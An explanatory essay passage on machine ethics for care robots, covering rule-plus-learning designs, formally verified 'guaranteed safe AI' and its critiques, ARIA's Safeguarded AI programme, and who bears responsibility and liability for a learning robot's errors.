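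Many designs combine rules with learning. A robot might use learned predictions to choose doses but never exceed a fixed limit. That limit prevents it from helping the rare patient who needs more. A rule such as "no sedatives after alcohol" also still depends on the robot having learned to recognise when a patient has been drinking. Rules can also serve as a default when there is no time to think. Stenseke traces this idea to the philosopher R. M. Hare, who contrasted the "prole", who relies on intuition, with the "archangel", who reflects on every case. The robot then needs a way to decide when to reflect, and that decision can also be wrong or come too late.

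Shaw and colleagues propose groups of learning machines that adjust towards one another's moral judgements. If three robots rate the acceptability of the lie about the husband at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and give each other equal weight, they will settle on 0.5. The robots provably converge under suitable conditions, but their shared judgement can still be wrong, for example if they all start with the same prejudice and therefore keep it.

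A robot can also leave difficult decisions to people. This takes up nurses' time, and it is too slow for a driverless car about to crash. The robot must also recognise which decisions are difficult. If it doesn't recognise a moral problem in telling the patient that her husband is at work, it will tell her without asking anyone. Sparrow's argument is another reason to doubt that machines can identify moral dilemmas reliably.

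Restricting what a robot does makes it easier to guarantee that it acts morally. Shaw and colleagues think we can prove an action moral only in a sufficiently limited setting. The proof must also be relative to a chosen moral theory, because theories such as Kant's and Mill's conflict. But the robot's surroundings have to be restricted too. Even a robot that only brings water can endanger a patient who must not drink before an operation.

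### Proving safety relative to a model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of dangerous systems should provide quantitative safety guarantees, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee, such as a checkable proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a care robot, the specification might require that a person's chance of falling within eight hours of taking a sedative stay below one in 10,000.

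This improves on checking the robot's outputs alone, because whether a dose is safe depends on what happens next. But the guarantee applies to the real ward only if the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for error. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

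$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

After 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, but only about 37% if $\varepsilon$ is one in 1,000. Using the formula also requires knowing $\varepsilon$, which a new drug or an unusual patient could increase without anyone noticing.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring safety in every case, without estimating how likely each is. The guarantee may fail if the list leaves out something the person does, but if the list includes everything physically possible, the verifier may approve almost nothing. For example, it could reject a prescription for harmless doses because the patient could save them up and take them all at once.

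In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that strong guarantees against major threats from AI are unlikely in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's authors, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

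Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. That is plausible, but the model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can read or check. They also say that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a doctor, for example, can look for mistakes in a written assumption about a drug, though the assumption may still be false.

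Dalrymple has also directed a programme based on these ideas at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand its mathematical tools instead, because general AI systems had improved faster than expected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, these tools should let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified products quickly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the programme's applications were originally physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees, but will now focus on cybersecurity. The approach should work better there, because engineers can describe software far more exactly than a hospital ward.

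### Who answers for the remaining errors?

Suppose a maker has good evidence that its robot gets at most one decision in 10,000 wrong. If 1,000 robots each make 50 decisions a day, they could still make five wrong decisions on an average day.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for a learning robot's errors, because people are responsible only for what they control. The robot's makers, owners and users can't predict what it will do, so in his view they don't control it. He called this a "responsibility gap".

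In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) reply that a lack of control may rule out moral blame but not legal liability. Parents can be liable for damage their children cause, and factory owners for damage their workers cause, even if they did not control the events. Under an old legal principle, whoever takes the profit should also bear the losses. Society then has to decide which risks it will accept and how to compensate people who are harmed.

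Matthias's argument also dismisses moral blame too quickly. The maker can't predict which decisions will be wrong, but it can predict roughly how many, and it decides whether to sell the robot. A hospital can also be blamed if it chooses to move the robot from a home for the elderly to a children's ward, where the evidence about its error rate no longer applies.

We can't judge whether selling the robot was reasonable from its error rate alone because, as Marino and Tamburrini point out, the rare errors may be disastrous. In five wrong decisions, the robot could bring five glasses of water late or give five fatal overdoses.

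The law may not compensate every victim. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts must also consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning. But a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court might decide that a robot with a very low error rate meets this standard even though it has injured a patient. Compensating that patient would require a different scheme, such as a fund that pays for any injury the robots cause.

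Compensation doesn't settle who was to blame. Sparrow holds designers and users responsible for whatever a machine does, even in situations they couldn't anticipate, and says this can be a strong reason not to use the machine. Stenseke would also ask whether someone who acted wrongly had the time and knowledge to do better. A robot that gives a fatal dose may have had only two seconds to decide, but its makers had months to set that limit, and the hospital chose to give it access to the drugs.
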